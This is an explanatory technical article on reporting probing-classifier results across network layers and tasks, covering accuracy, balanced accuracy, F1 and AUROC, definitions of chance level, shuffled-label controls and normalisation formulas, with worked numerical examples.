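# Reporting and Comparing Probing Classifier Results Across Layers and Tasks

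## Probes, layers and the scores they produce

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe learns. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the activations carry information about grammatical number in a form the probe can use. Researchers use probes on language, image and speech networks, mainly to find the depth at which a property becomes available. They then compare the probes' scores across layers, properties and networks.

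Depth here means position in a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the new list, called its activations, to the next layer. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for, so researchers need a method of reading them. Belinkov's (2021) critical survey, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors standing for single words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image networks layer by layer and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the model. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, their probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last of sixteen blocks, rising slightly once along the way.

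### From activations to a layer profile

Belinkov writes a probe's score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the network, D_O is the network's training data, and D_P is the labelled dataset used to train and test the probe. Changing any of these four terms can change the score for a given layer, such as layer 11.

Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that takes raw audio directly into its language-model layers. They ran 4,620 utterances from TIMIT, a corpus of read speech, through the frozen network and stored the activations at 49 depths (the embedding that enters the first layer and the outputs of all 48 layers). Each 40-millisecond slice of audio gives 3,840 numbers at each depth. For one task, they labelled every slice with the phone (speech sound) that fills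 most of it, out of 57 phones. They then sampled at most 80,000 slices and split them into five parts, with no speaker in more than one part. At each depth, they trained a linear probe on four parts and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each part had been the test set once. The mean of the five results is the score for that depth. They used the same slices and the same split at every depth.

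For each class, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It predicts the class with the largest total. Test items must come from outside the training set because a probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training items.

On clean slices, where one phone fills at least 80% of the window, the phone probe scored 0.04 at the embedding, 0.65 at layer 11, 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at the last layer. The full row of 49 scores is the phone task's layer profile.

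A rising stretch in such a profile does not mean that the later layers have more information about the input. Alain and Bengio point out that processing can only preserve or lose information. What rises is the ease with which a linear classifier can separate the classes. (The argument covers a layer as a whole. The activations at a single word can gain information, since a transformer's attention mechanism copies material from one position to another.)

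### Accuracy and its alternatives

Probing tasks differ most visibly in their number of classes. For example, a probe might label the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, which is a two-class task, or assign a word one of eleven parts of speech. Published studies have used similar tasks. Rahul and colleagues probed for whether a slice of speech is voiced, and Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probed an image network for the number of objects in a picture, from one to ten.

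An invented test set for the two-class task has 90 singular and 10 plural sentences. A probe correctly labels 81 of the singular sentences and 5 of the plural ones. The table compares its scores with those of a constant classifier that always outputs "singular".

| Score | Calculation for the probe | Probe | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (81 + 5) / 100 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | (81/90 + 5/10) / 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
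| Macro-averaged F1 | (0.92 + 0.42) / 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Micro-averaged F1 | 2·86 / (2·86 + 14 + 14) | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Accuracy is the share of items a classifier labels correctly. It does not show which classes the errors fall in, and here a useless classifier has higher accuracy than one that finds half the plurals.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class recalls, where a class's recall is the share of its items that the probe labels correctly. Every class counts equally, however rare. In the eleven-class task, a probe that mislabels every word of a class making up 1% of the test set, and labels everything else correctly, has an accuracy of 0.99 and a balanced accuracy of 10/11, or 0.91. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this score macro recall and shows that it does not change with class frequencies if the recalls stay the same. The average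 does not show how much the recalls differ between classes. Opitz re-scored a 2017 competition in labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two winning systems had recalls of 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2%, while the fifth-placed system had recalls of 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8%. The winning system's mean was about one point higher, but the fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight.

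F1 also takes account of precision, the share of the items the probe assigned to a class that belong to it. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean of the class F1 scores. Because precision depends on how common the other classes are, macro-F1 shifts with the label balance even if the probe treats each class exactly as before. A reader also cannot tell from the score whether missed items or false alarms lowered it. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use under the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes before taking the harmonic mean. In their most drastic example, a classifier gets 10,000 of 10,200 items wrong, all in the same direction, and scores 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second.

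Micro-averaged F1 is calculated from the pooled hits and errors of all classes. When every item has exactly one label, it equals accuracy, as the table shows, so it has the same weakness and reporting both adds no information.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to two-class tasks in which the probe outputs a graded score. It is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. With positives at 0.9 and 0.4 and negatives at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is calculated without a cut-off, so it does not show whether the chosen cut-off is bad. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.8 and the negatives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, AUROC is 1, yet a cut-off at 0.5 labels every item positive.

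When positives are rare, many negatives can outrank a typical positive even if AUROC is high. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express AUROC as one minus the share of negatives that outrank a positive, averaged over all positives. For 10 positives among 10,000 items, an AUROC of 0.99 means that the average positive has about 100 negatives above it. For an eleven-class task, researchers have to compute AUROC for each pair of classes, or for each class against the rest, and average the results.

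### Which comparisons the scores allow

Comparing two layers of one network on one task is the safest use of these scores. The number of classes, label balance and label errors are the same, and Rahul and colleagues also kept the items, the split and the probe's starting weights the same. Probe capacity can still differ. ResNet-50's layers grow wider with depth, and Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, so their probe had 256 inputs at the first block and 2,048 at the last. The largest single fall in error, from 0.51 to 0.41, coincides with a doubling of the inputs, but two earlier doublings brought almost no change, so width is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Scarce training data would make the problem worse, since the probe on a wide layer has more weights to fit.

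Probe accuracies cannot distinguish between layers when accuracy is at its maximum at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), for example, reports accuracies of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images.

Two tasks at the same layer are much harder to compare, because many things change at once. At layer 11 of Gemma-4-12B, the phone probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 and the voicing probe at least 0.82. This does not show that the network represents voicing better, because blind guessing succeeds far more often with two classes than with 57. The phone probe also had fewer training examples per class, since each probe could train on at most 64,000 slices, an average of about 1,100 per phone and 32,000 per voicing class. The highest achievable scores may differ too, because a 40-millisecond slice often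 straddles two phones, which makes its label partly wrong. When Rahul and colleagues restricted the phone task to clean slices, the peak score barely changed (0.646, against 0.649 for all slices), so blurred labels probably did not hold it down.

When two networks are compared on the same test set, the classes and their balance are the same, but the probes can still differ in size. A linear probe for eleven classes has 8,459 parameters on activations of width 768 and 42,251 on activations of width 3,840. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) names two drawbacks of larger probes: they need more data, and they may learn the task themselves instead of extracting what the activations already encode. Belinkov reports that the few studies that tried several probes mostly found the same ranking of representations with each, but that the ranking can reverse once researchers subtract what a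 probe could have memorised. The networks have usually been trained on different data too, so a difference in scores supports a conclusion about the two trained models but rarely one about their architectures.

The number of classes and the score ceiling affect the shape of a profile as well as its level, so comparing shapes alone can mislead. Rahul and colleagues found that a probe for speaker identity reached 99.7% accuracy at layer 6 and 1.6% at layer 24, whereas the score for the speaker's gender stayed within 5% of its peak from layer 1 to layer 33. The network may well discard identity and keep gender. But the gender task has only two classes and a score at the ceiling, so its signal could weaken considerably before any prediction changed, while a task with several hundred speakers has no such margin. Label balance also affects the shape when the score is accuracy, because a probe that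 falls back on the most common class flattens the low end of the curve. Small datasets or over-large probes can add bumps or level out real differences. Comparing networks of different depths also requires deciding which layers to match.

### Decodability and use

A high score on held-out items shows that probes of the chosen family can decode the property from those activations on data like the test data, but not that the network uses the property to produce its output. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it.

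Testing whether a model uses the information a probe recovers requires an intervention. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and takes its answer from a summary vector called the CLS token, to count black shapes without error. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the run on one picture into the run on another to see whether the predicted count changed to match. In the middle layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the count poorly, yet copying those patches' activations flipped the prediction. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90%, but copying had no effect. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% by the middle layers, but copying its activations affected the prediction only in the last layers.

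Some of this follows from the design, because nothing in an object patch can reach the output after the last attention step. The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to explain. It was found in a single small network with synthetic pictures, although Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. In Chameleon-7B, a second case, the profile was flat at 1.000 and so did not indicate that the causal effect was at layer 5.

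Other interventions have had mixed results. Belinkov cites Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead erased properties from the activations, and found that a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss of performance. A small loss does not rule out that the model uses the property, because redundant copies of the information elsewhere in the network can preserve the behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research.

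A probe may not track the property it was trained to detect. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Among probes on one language model with statistically equivalent AUROC, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. With training data that broke the correlation, the shift for near-best probes dropped to between 2 and 28%. Probes with equivalent AUROC were therefore tracking different things, and much of the problem came from the probing dataset rather than the network.

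Barez and colleagues accept using probes to compare how strongly different layers encode a property, but they consider it a misuse to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent. The probe may be too simple to decode the property in the form the network stores it. In the middle layers Huang and Chang studied, the poorly decodable patches were the ones that changed the answer.

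## What counts as chance level

Because guessing is right more often when there are fewer classes, researchers who compare probing tasks usually correct for chance first. The common formula is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the probe's accuracy and c is the chance level. It maps chance-level accuracy to 0 and perfect accuracy to 1. The chance level is the accuracy expected of a predictor that uses nothing from the activations. There are many such predictors, and their accuracies differ widely on skewed labels, so a normalised score means little unless researchers report which predictor they used to calculate c.

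### Guessing blind

Take a predictor that never looks at the input and names class k with probability q_k. If a share p_k of the test items belongs to class k, the predictor's expected accuracy is q_1·p_1 + q_2·p_2 + … + q_K·p_K, where K is the number of classes. The usual formulas for c differ only in the q values:

- Uniform guessing gives every class the same probability, so c = 1/K however skewed the labels are.
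- Proportional guessing names each class as often as it occurs, so c is the sum of the squared label frequencies.
- The best constant answer is always the most common class, so c is that class's share of the items.

The distinction between kinds of chance level is older than probing. *A BASIC program for classification analysis using proportional and maximum chance estimates* (Schlottmann, 1989) offered software for computing both estimates. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) describes chance correction as a comparison with uniformly distributed random predictions.

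Take again the invented test set of 90 singular and 10 plural sentences, this time with a probe whose accuracy is 0.92.

| Definition of chance | c | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.42/0.50 = 0.84 |
| Proportional guessing | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.10/0.18 = 0.56 |
| Best constant answer | 0.90 | 0.02/0.10 = 0.20 |

The probe makes 8 errors per 100 items, and a rule that always outputs "singular" makes 10. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, the probe scores 0.84 if chance is set at 50%, but 0.20 if chance is set at the rule's 90% accuracy. Readers will think the probe is strong if they see only the first score and weak if they see only the second.

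The three values always come in this order. The expected accuracy of a predictor that ignores the input is a weighted average of the label frequencies. This average cannot exceed the largest frequency, so no such predictor can do better than always guessing the most common label. The sum of the squared frequencies cannot fall below 1/K. When all classes are equally common, the three values are equal.

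*Probing via Prompting* (2022) lists a chance figure and a majority figure for each of its probing tasks on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), chance is 50.0% and the majority rate is 78.33%. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), the figures are 1.52% and 33.36%. A linear probe on the last layer reached 81.21% on coreference and 77.43% on semantic roles. The normalised scores, which are not in the paper but follow from its accuracies, are 0.62 and 0.77 with uniform guessing as c, and 0.13 and 0.66 with the majority rate as c. Although the probe's raw accuracy is higher on coreference, it is only 2.88 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

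The same table suggests that the majority-class definition better describes a probe that has found nothing. On a GPT-2 with random weights, all three probing methods scored exactly 78.33% on coreference. This is expected, since a classifier trained without useful inputs gets the most answers right by always predicting the most common label. If c were 0.50, these probes would have a normalised score of 0.57.

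For plain accuracy on skewed labels, the best constant answer is the safest of the three formulas. The researcher should pick the constant from the training labels and score it on the test labels, as with the probe. If the two sets have different label frequencies, picking the constant from the test labels uses information that was not available when training the probe.

### A rule for many tasks at once

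In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) use the best constant answer as the baseline across a suite of tasks. For each task and input size n, they define chance level as the probability of the most likely answer. A model that ignores its input therefore scores at most 0 in expectation. They score the outputs of complete transformers instead of probes, but they also have to compare accuracies between tasks with different answer distributions.

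The accuracy of always giving the same answer can depend heavily on input size. In their majority task, the answer is 1 if at least half of n random bits are 1, so ties make 1 the more common answer. With 8 bits, a tie has a probability of 70/256, or 0.27, and the remaining 0.73 splits evenly, so always answering 1 is right 64% of the time. With 256 bits, ties are rare, and always answering 1 is right 52% of the time.

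Another of their tasks asks a model to follow a chain of three lookups through a string of symbols. The answer is one of four symbols, or a null answer if the chain breaks off. The chain often breaks in short strings, so always giving the null answer is right 68% of the time at n = 8. From n = 32 upwards, the best constant answer is right about a quarter of the time. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved at a normalised score of 0.90. By the formula, that requires a raw accuracy of 0.97 at n = 8 and about 0.93 on the longer strings. If c were based on uniform guessing over the five answers, the required accuracy would be 0.92 at every length. Chance level can also vary within a probing dataset when label frequencies vary with sentence length, and a single c for the whole dataset then hides that variation.

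For tasks whose answer is a sequence, Altabaa and colleagues instead set c = 0 and report the accuracy without normalising it, because the chance of guessing the whole sequence correctly shrinks with each additional output. When the task is to add two n-bit numbers, for example, they count an answer as correct only if all n + 1 bits of the sum are right. For two random 8-bit numbers, the most likely sum is 255, which comes up once in 256 additions on average. If they scored each bit separately, a constant answer could be right at least half the time.

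However, whole-sequence scoring does not always bring chance close to 0. Altabaa and colleagues note one exception, a task in which the model reads a balanced string of one type of bracket and outputs, after each bracket, which symbols may legally follow. Nesting is unlimited, so the legal set depends only on whether any bracket is still open. All strings that stay open until the end therefore have the same answer sequence, and about a quarter of long strings are of this kind. Models that failed the task at n = 128 or more scored between 0.20 and 0.33, close to what a model would score by always giving that sequence. Setting c = 0 did not affect their grade, because the threshold was far above these scores, but on a graded scale it would make such a model look partly successful.

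Skewed labels can cause the same problem for probes. Suppose a researcher applies the 90/10 probe to sequences of ten independent items and counts a sequence as correct only if all ten answers are right. Always answering "singular" gets 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the sequences right. If the probe's errors are independent, it gets 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, right. The probe's score is 0.43 with c = 0 and 0.13 with c = 0.35.

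### Probes trained on shuffled labels

The definitions so far use hypothetical predictors, but a researcher can also measure chance by training a real probe on labels that have no connection to the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical procedure, which is to permute the training labels at random, leave the activations and test labels unchanged, and train and score the probe as usual. The same paper warns against using a random projection instead. Multiplying the activations by a random matrix compresses them but keeps some of their information, so a probe trained on the result does not measure chance.

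On balanced labels, the measured value is close to 1/K. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions, with equal numbers of training examples for each, and reported 10.6% for shuffled labels against a stated chance level of 10.0%. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffled-label probes on 13 language models averaged 0.332 on a three-way task. These results help check for errors in the code, such as test items leaking into the training set, but they cannot help to choose between the formulas, which all give the same value when the classes are equal in size.

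When labels are skewed, the chance level measured with shuffled labels should depend on the probe. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights cannot fit random labels, so it predicts the most common class every time, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 in the 90/10 task. A probe with enough weights to memorise the shuffled labels will predict each class roughly as often as it occurs, which gives about 0.82. Two laboratories with identical data could therefore measure different chance levels if they regularise their probes differently.

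The shuffled-label probe is useful mainly because it can go through every step the real probe does, including the choice of a best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a medical question correctly. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the theoretical 0.5, but the best-layer values ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 across four models and four styles of wording. The highest of many noisy scores tends to lie above their average, so a best-layer score should be compared with the best-layer score from shuffled labels. In this case the real probes scored 0.710 to 0.770, above the entire shuffled-label range.

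### When position gives the answer away

A shuffle can also be partial. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed a language model's vocabulary vectors for categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One control shuffles the labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. If the members of a category tend to be short, common words, the shuffled labels still fall mostly on such words, and a probe can learn that pattern. The chance level therefore includes whatever a probe can predict from the properties the shuffle holds fixed.

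For probes that label every token in a sequence, the most important case is the token's position. The best guess from position alone is the most common label at that position, so the chance level is that label's share at each position, averaged over all test tokens. This is never lower than the accuracy of always guessing the single most common label overall, and it is higher whenever the most common label changes along the sequence.

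*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from activations taken at different points in a model's written reasoning. To control for position, it shuffles the labels within each position. This leaves each position's success rate unchanged, so a control probe can learn only those rates. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, on average by 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper also uses a second control that assigns one random label to all items at a position. This is a type of control task, though control tasks usually assign random labels by word type.

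*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compares layer profiles across three tasks with 2, 6 and 11 classes, and position affects the chance level in the eleven-class task. That task uses strings of nested brackets, and the label at each bracket is the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10. Jiang normalises using uniform guessing as the chance level, so c = 1/11, or 0.09. But depth is always odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number, so position alone rules out five or six of the eleven depths. The label is also always 1 at the first bracket and 0 at the last.

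As a control, Jiang gave each string the complete label sequence of another string, which keeps the link between position and label. Probes trained on these labels had an accuracy close to 0.242 on the bracket task at every layer. If the labels were the same eleven depths, a probe that had learned only position would have a normalised score of (0.242 − 0.091)/0.909, or 0.17, instead of 0. At the first layer of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the reported normalised score is 0.73, equivalent to a raw accuracy of 0.756. Using 0.242 as the chance level c lowers the normalised score to 0.68.

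These adjusted scores are not Jiang's, and they depend on an assumption. The appendix that reports the control does not restate the label set or define "position-conditional baseline", its term for 0.242. That figure is also too low to be the accuracy of guessing the most common depth at each position, which would be more than 30% under Jiang's rules for generating strings of 40 brackets. With c = 0.30, the LSTM's score would be 0.65.

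For the other two tasks, the shuffled-label baseline is close to 1/K. It is 0.5000 for the two-class task, which tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and 0.1771 for the six-class task, which tracks the order of three shuffled objects and has a 1/K of 0.1667. Using 1/K throughout therefore favours the bracket task. The bias is too small to overturn Jiang's comparison, because the same LSTM layer has a normalised score of 0.10 on the two-class task and 0.14 on the six-class task, but it could change the result of a comparison between tasks whose scores differ by 0.1.

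### When 1/K is the right value

Uniform guessing, proportional guessing and a constant answer all have the same expected balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the per-class recalls, so there is no need to choose between them as the baseline. A predictor that ignores the input names class k with the same probability, q_k, whatever the true class is, so its expected recall on class k is q_k. These probabilities add up to 1, so their mean over K classes is 1/K. scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* has an option that rescales the result so that random performance scores 0.

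Calculating balanced accuracy requires the original predictions, because probes with the same accuracy can have different balanced accuracies. The 90/10 probe with an accuracy of 0.92 might label 88 of 90 singulars and 4 of 10 plurals correctly. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.69, or 0.38 after normalising with c = 1/2. If it instead labels 82 singulars and all 10 plurals correctly, its balanced accuracy is 0.96, or 0.91 after normalising.

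AUROC has a similar advantage, since random scores give 0.5 at any label balance. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses AUROC as the main measure and balanced accuracy as a secondary one, on a task where always predicting the majority class gives high accuracy. Neither measure removes the effect of position. A predictor with access to position can score items differently based on it, so its balanced accuracy can exceed 1/K and its AUROC can exceed 0.5.

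For balanced accuracy, K should count only the classes that occur in the test data, because a class with no test items has no recall. In Jiang's second bracket task, built from real Python functions, each token's label is the number of brackets open at that point, including any inside comments and quoted text. Only 7 of 16 possible label values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, although an appendix describes the task as having 11 classes. Chance for balanced accuracy over the values that occur is 1/7.

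For plain accuracy on this task, the exact K matters much less than the label skew. Probes at the input layer reached 85.9% on Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and 81.6% on Mamba-130M, which uses a running memory instead of attention. The Pythia score normalises to between 0.84 and 0.85 whether K is 7, 11 or 16. If the most common count covered 80% of the tokens, normalising against a constant guess of that count would lower the score to about 0.3. Overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55, which suggests that at least some probes handled the common, shallow counts well and missed most of the rare ones. Jiang attributes the high input-layer scores to the label skew and concludes that the task cannot support any claim about absolute readability.

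## How scores are normalised against chance

The chance-normalised score, (a − c)/(1 − c), is the share of chance-level errors that a probe removes, where a is the probe's accuracy and c is the chosen chance level. Blind guessing gets a share 1 − c of the test items wrong and the probe gets a share 1 − a wrong, a difference of a − c. Dividing this difference by 1 − c gives the score. For example, in an invented test set with eleven classes and ten items per class, uniform guessing gets 100 of the 110 items wrong on average, and a probe with an accuracy of 0.60 gets 44 wrong. The probe removes 56 of the 100 errors, so its score is 0.56.

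The same formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a probe is always right on a fraction k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, with chance accuracy c. Its overall accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives (a − c)/(1 − c). Few real probes behave like this, since many of their errors fall on classes close to the right one. For example, a probe for nesting depth that is always off by one level captures a lot of information about depth, but its accuracy is 0 and its normalised score is negative.

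A negative score means the probe does worse than chance. The lowest possible value is −c/(1 − c), which is −1 for two balanced classes and −0.1 for eleven. Sharma, Katti and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchic-EEG2Text*, use the formula, multiplied by 100, to score models that identify the word a person was reading from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Each of their tests has N candidate words, where N is between five and ten, and the same number of test recordings for each word, so chance is c = 1/N, which varies from 0.20 to 0.10.

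### Kappa, Youden's index and AUROC

Cohen's kappa, originally a measure of agreement between two annotators, has the same form but a different chance term. For a probe with accuracy a, it is (a − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_e is the accuracy expected if the probe's outputs were paired with the labels at random. If a share p_k of all items belongs to class k, and the probe outputs class k for a share r_k of all items, then p_e = r_1·p_1 + r_2·p_2 + … + r_K·p_K. Kappa compares each probe with random guessing that outputs each class as often as that probe does.

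When all classes are equally common, p_e is 1/K whatever the probe outputs, and kappa equals the chance-normalised accuracy. On skewed labels the two differ. Two probes with an accuracy of 0.92 on the 90/10 test set have the same normalised accuracy but can have different kappas. If one labels 88 singulars and 4 plurals correctly, it outputs "singular" 94 times, so p_e is 0.9 · 0.94 + 0.1 · 0.06 = 0.852 and kappa is 0.46. If the other labels 82 singulars and all 10 plurals correctly, p_e is 0.756 and kappa is 0.67.

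Balanced accuracy on a two-class task has a chance level of 1/2, so the formula reduces to twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. This equals the sum of the two recalls minus 1, which medical statisticians call Youden's index. A probe with recalls of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.4.

Normalising against chance turns AUROC into 2·AUROC − 1. Without tied scores, this is the share of positive–negative pairs that the probe ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. If five of six pairs are in the right order, the normalised score is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. If a researcher calculates AUROC from predicted labels instead of graded scores, counting ties as half, the result equals balanced accuracy, and 2·AUROC − 1 equals Youden's index.

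### Subtraction, division and a 50% baseline

Researchers also use simpler rules, and these can rank the same two probes differently. The table compares two invented probes, a two-class probe with an accuracy of 0.80 and an eleven-class probe with an accuracy of 0.60, both with c = 1/K.

| Rule | Two classes, a = 0.80 | Eleven classes, a = 0.60 | Perfect probe, two / eleven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
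| Raw accuracy, a | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 / 1 |
| Chance-normalised, (a − c)/(1 − c) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1 / 1 |
| Subtraction, a − c | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.91 |
| Division, a/c | 1.6 | 6.6 | 2 / 11 |
| Chance mapped to 50% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 / 1 |

The last column explains most of the disagreement. Subtracting the chance rate gives chance performance a score of zero on every task, but the maximum score still depends on the chance rate. A perfect two-class probe scores 0.50, while an eleven-class probe that gets four items in ten wrong scores 0.51. The score shows how many more items per hundred the probe gets right than blind guessing does. This is useful when the number of correct answers matters, but it is a poor measure of how completely a probe recovers a property, because a two-class probe can gain at most 50 points over chance.

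Dividing accuracy by chance makes the problem worse, since the maximum score is 1/c. An eleven-class probe needs an accuracy of only 0.18 to match a perfect two-class probe. The result also depends heavily on how researchers score a test. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) present each multiple-choice question several times with the options rotated, and count the share of correct answers. With four options, chance is 1/4. If they had required a correct answer in all four rotations, chance would have been 1/256 for independent guesses, and the maximum score would have risen from 4 to 256.

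Li and colleagues tested 230 text-and-image models on twelve abilities, ranging from object permanence to tool use, by scoring their answers rather than using probes. Their main chart shows accuracy "normalized by chance level", with the details in an appendix. If a is accuracy and c is chance level, the phrase could mean either a/c or (a − c)/(1 − c). These formulas can rank abilities differently when the questions for each ability have different numbers of options. Because the chart compares abilities, the formula should appear beside it.

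Another convention rescales the normalised score so that chance is always 50% and a perfect probe scores 100%. Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) use it in *NeuroAtlas* for linear probes trained on frozen EEG models, on 17 brain–computer interface datasets whose tasks have between 2 and 40 classes. They halve the chance-normalised balanced accuracy and add 0.5. A balanced accuracy of 60% stays at 60% on a two-class task and becomes 79% on a 40-class task. The result is the two-class accuracy that would remove the same share of chance-level errors, so it is easy to read for anyone used to two-class tasks. However, differences between normalised scores are halved, and a reader who does not know the convention may take 50% on a 40-class task for a strong result. Kontras and colleagues argue that the common scale makes averages over tasks meaningful, which is a stronger claim than that chance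 and perfect scores match across tasks.

### Scaling to a ceiling

The rules so far treat perfect accuracy as the top of the scale, but some researchers instead use the best score that any probe has reached. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), a LessWrong post, tests whether probes that separate true from false statements in one dataset also work on others. It covers eight ways of fitting a probe, 18 datasets and ten layers of Meta's language model Llama-2-13b-chat. For each dataset, the author trained a probe with every method at every layer, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and used its test accuracy t as the reference. If a probe trained on another dataset has accuracy a on this one, its "recovered accuracy" is a/t, capped at 100%. Among probes from the middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80%, and the best probe recovered 92.8% on average.

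This formula does not subtract chance. On questions with two possible answers, a random probe is right half the time, so it recovers at least 50% of the best probe's accuracy on any dataset. If the best probe is only 62% accurate, a random probe recovers 81% and passes the 80% mark. When a commenter asked whether a random probe would score 100%, the author replied that it would probably do badly, because the reference comes from the best probe on each dataset. A random probe would indeed score 100% only if the best probe were also at chance, but hard datasets would still raise every probe's score. The post gives the reference accuracy for only one dataset (99.3%), so readers cannot redo the calculation for the others from the post alone.

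Subtracting the chance accuracy c from both the probe's accuracy a and the reference accuracy t gives a score of (a − c)/(t − c), which is 0 at chance and 1 at the reference accuracy. With t = 0.90 and c = 0.50, a probe with an accuracy of 0.72 recovers 80% by the post's formula, a/t, and 55% by the corrected one.

Jiang applies the same correction to the task accuracy a network loses when part of its activations is deleted. The loss is reported as (clean − ablated)/(clean − chance), where "clean" is the accuracy before the deletion and "ablated" the accuracy after it. The denominator matters when networks have different clean accuracies. On a two-class task with strings three times as long as those in training, Jiang's transformers had an accuracy of 66.6% and the LSTMs 100%. A deletion that reduced both to guessing would lower the transformers' accuracy by 16.6 points and the LSTMs' by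 50 points, but the relative loss would be 1 in both cases.

### Order within a task

Normalising cannot change which layer of a profile scores highest, as long as c is the same at every layer. Let layers i and j have accuracies a_i and a_j on one task. The difference between their normalised scores is

(a_i − c)/(1 − c) − (a_j − c)/(1 − c) = (a_i − a_j)/(1 − c).

Since c is below 1, the denominator is positive, so the difference between the two scores has the same sign as a_i − a_j. Layers therefore keep their order, including any ties, and the peak layer stays the same. The same holds for networks compared on one task. Subtraction, division, the 50% mapping and uncapped ceiling scaling also preserve the order, because each multiplies accuracy by a positive constant and adds or subtracts a constant.

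The proof also shows that normalising multiplies every difference and standard deviation by 1/(1 − c), which is 2 for two balanced classes, 1.2 for six and 1.1 for eleven. On the 90/10 test set, with the best constant answer as c, the factor is 10, so one percentage point of noise in the accuracy becomes ten points in the normalised score. Tolerances have to be rescaled too. For a balanced two-class task, a tolerance of half a percentage point of accuracy below the maximum becomes one point on the normalised scale.

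If c varies between layers, the proof no longer applies. Suppose shuffled labels give a chance accuracy of 0.55 at one layer and 0.50 at another. Accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79 then become 0.56 and 0.58, which reverses their order. Kappa can also reverse the order, because its chance term depends on the probe's outputs. The first of the 0.92 probes above has a kappa of 0.46. A probe that labels 81 singulars and all 10 plurals correctly has a lower accuracy, 0.91, but a higher kappa, 0.64. Capping scores at 100% can create ties but cannot reverse an order.

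Chance accuracy c usually differs between tasks, so normalising can reverse a ranking. In the table, the eleven-class probe has a higher normalised score than the two-class probe once its raw accuracy passes 0.64, even though the two-class probe's raw accuracy is 0.80.

### Parity, S3 and Dyck-2

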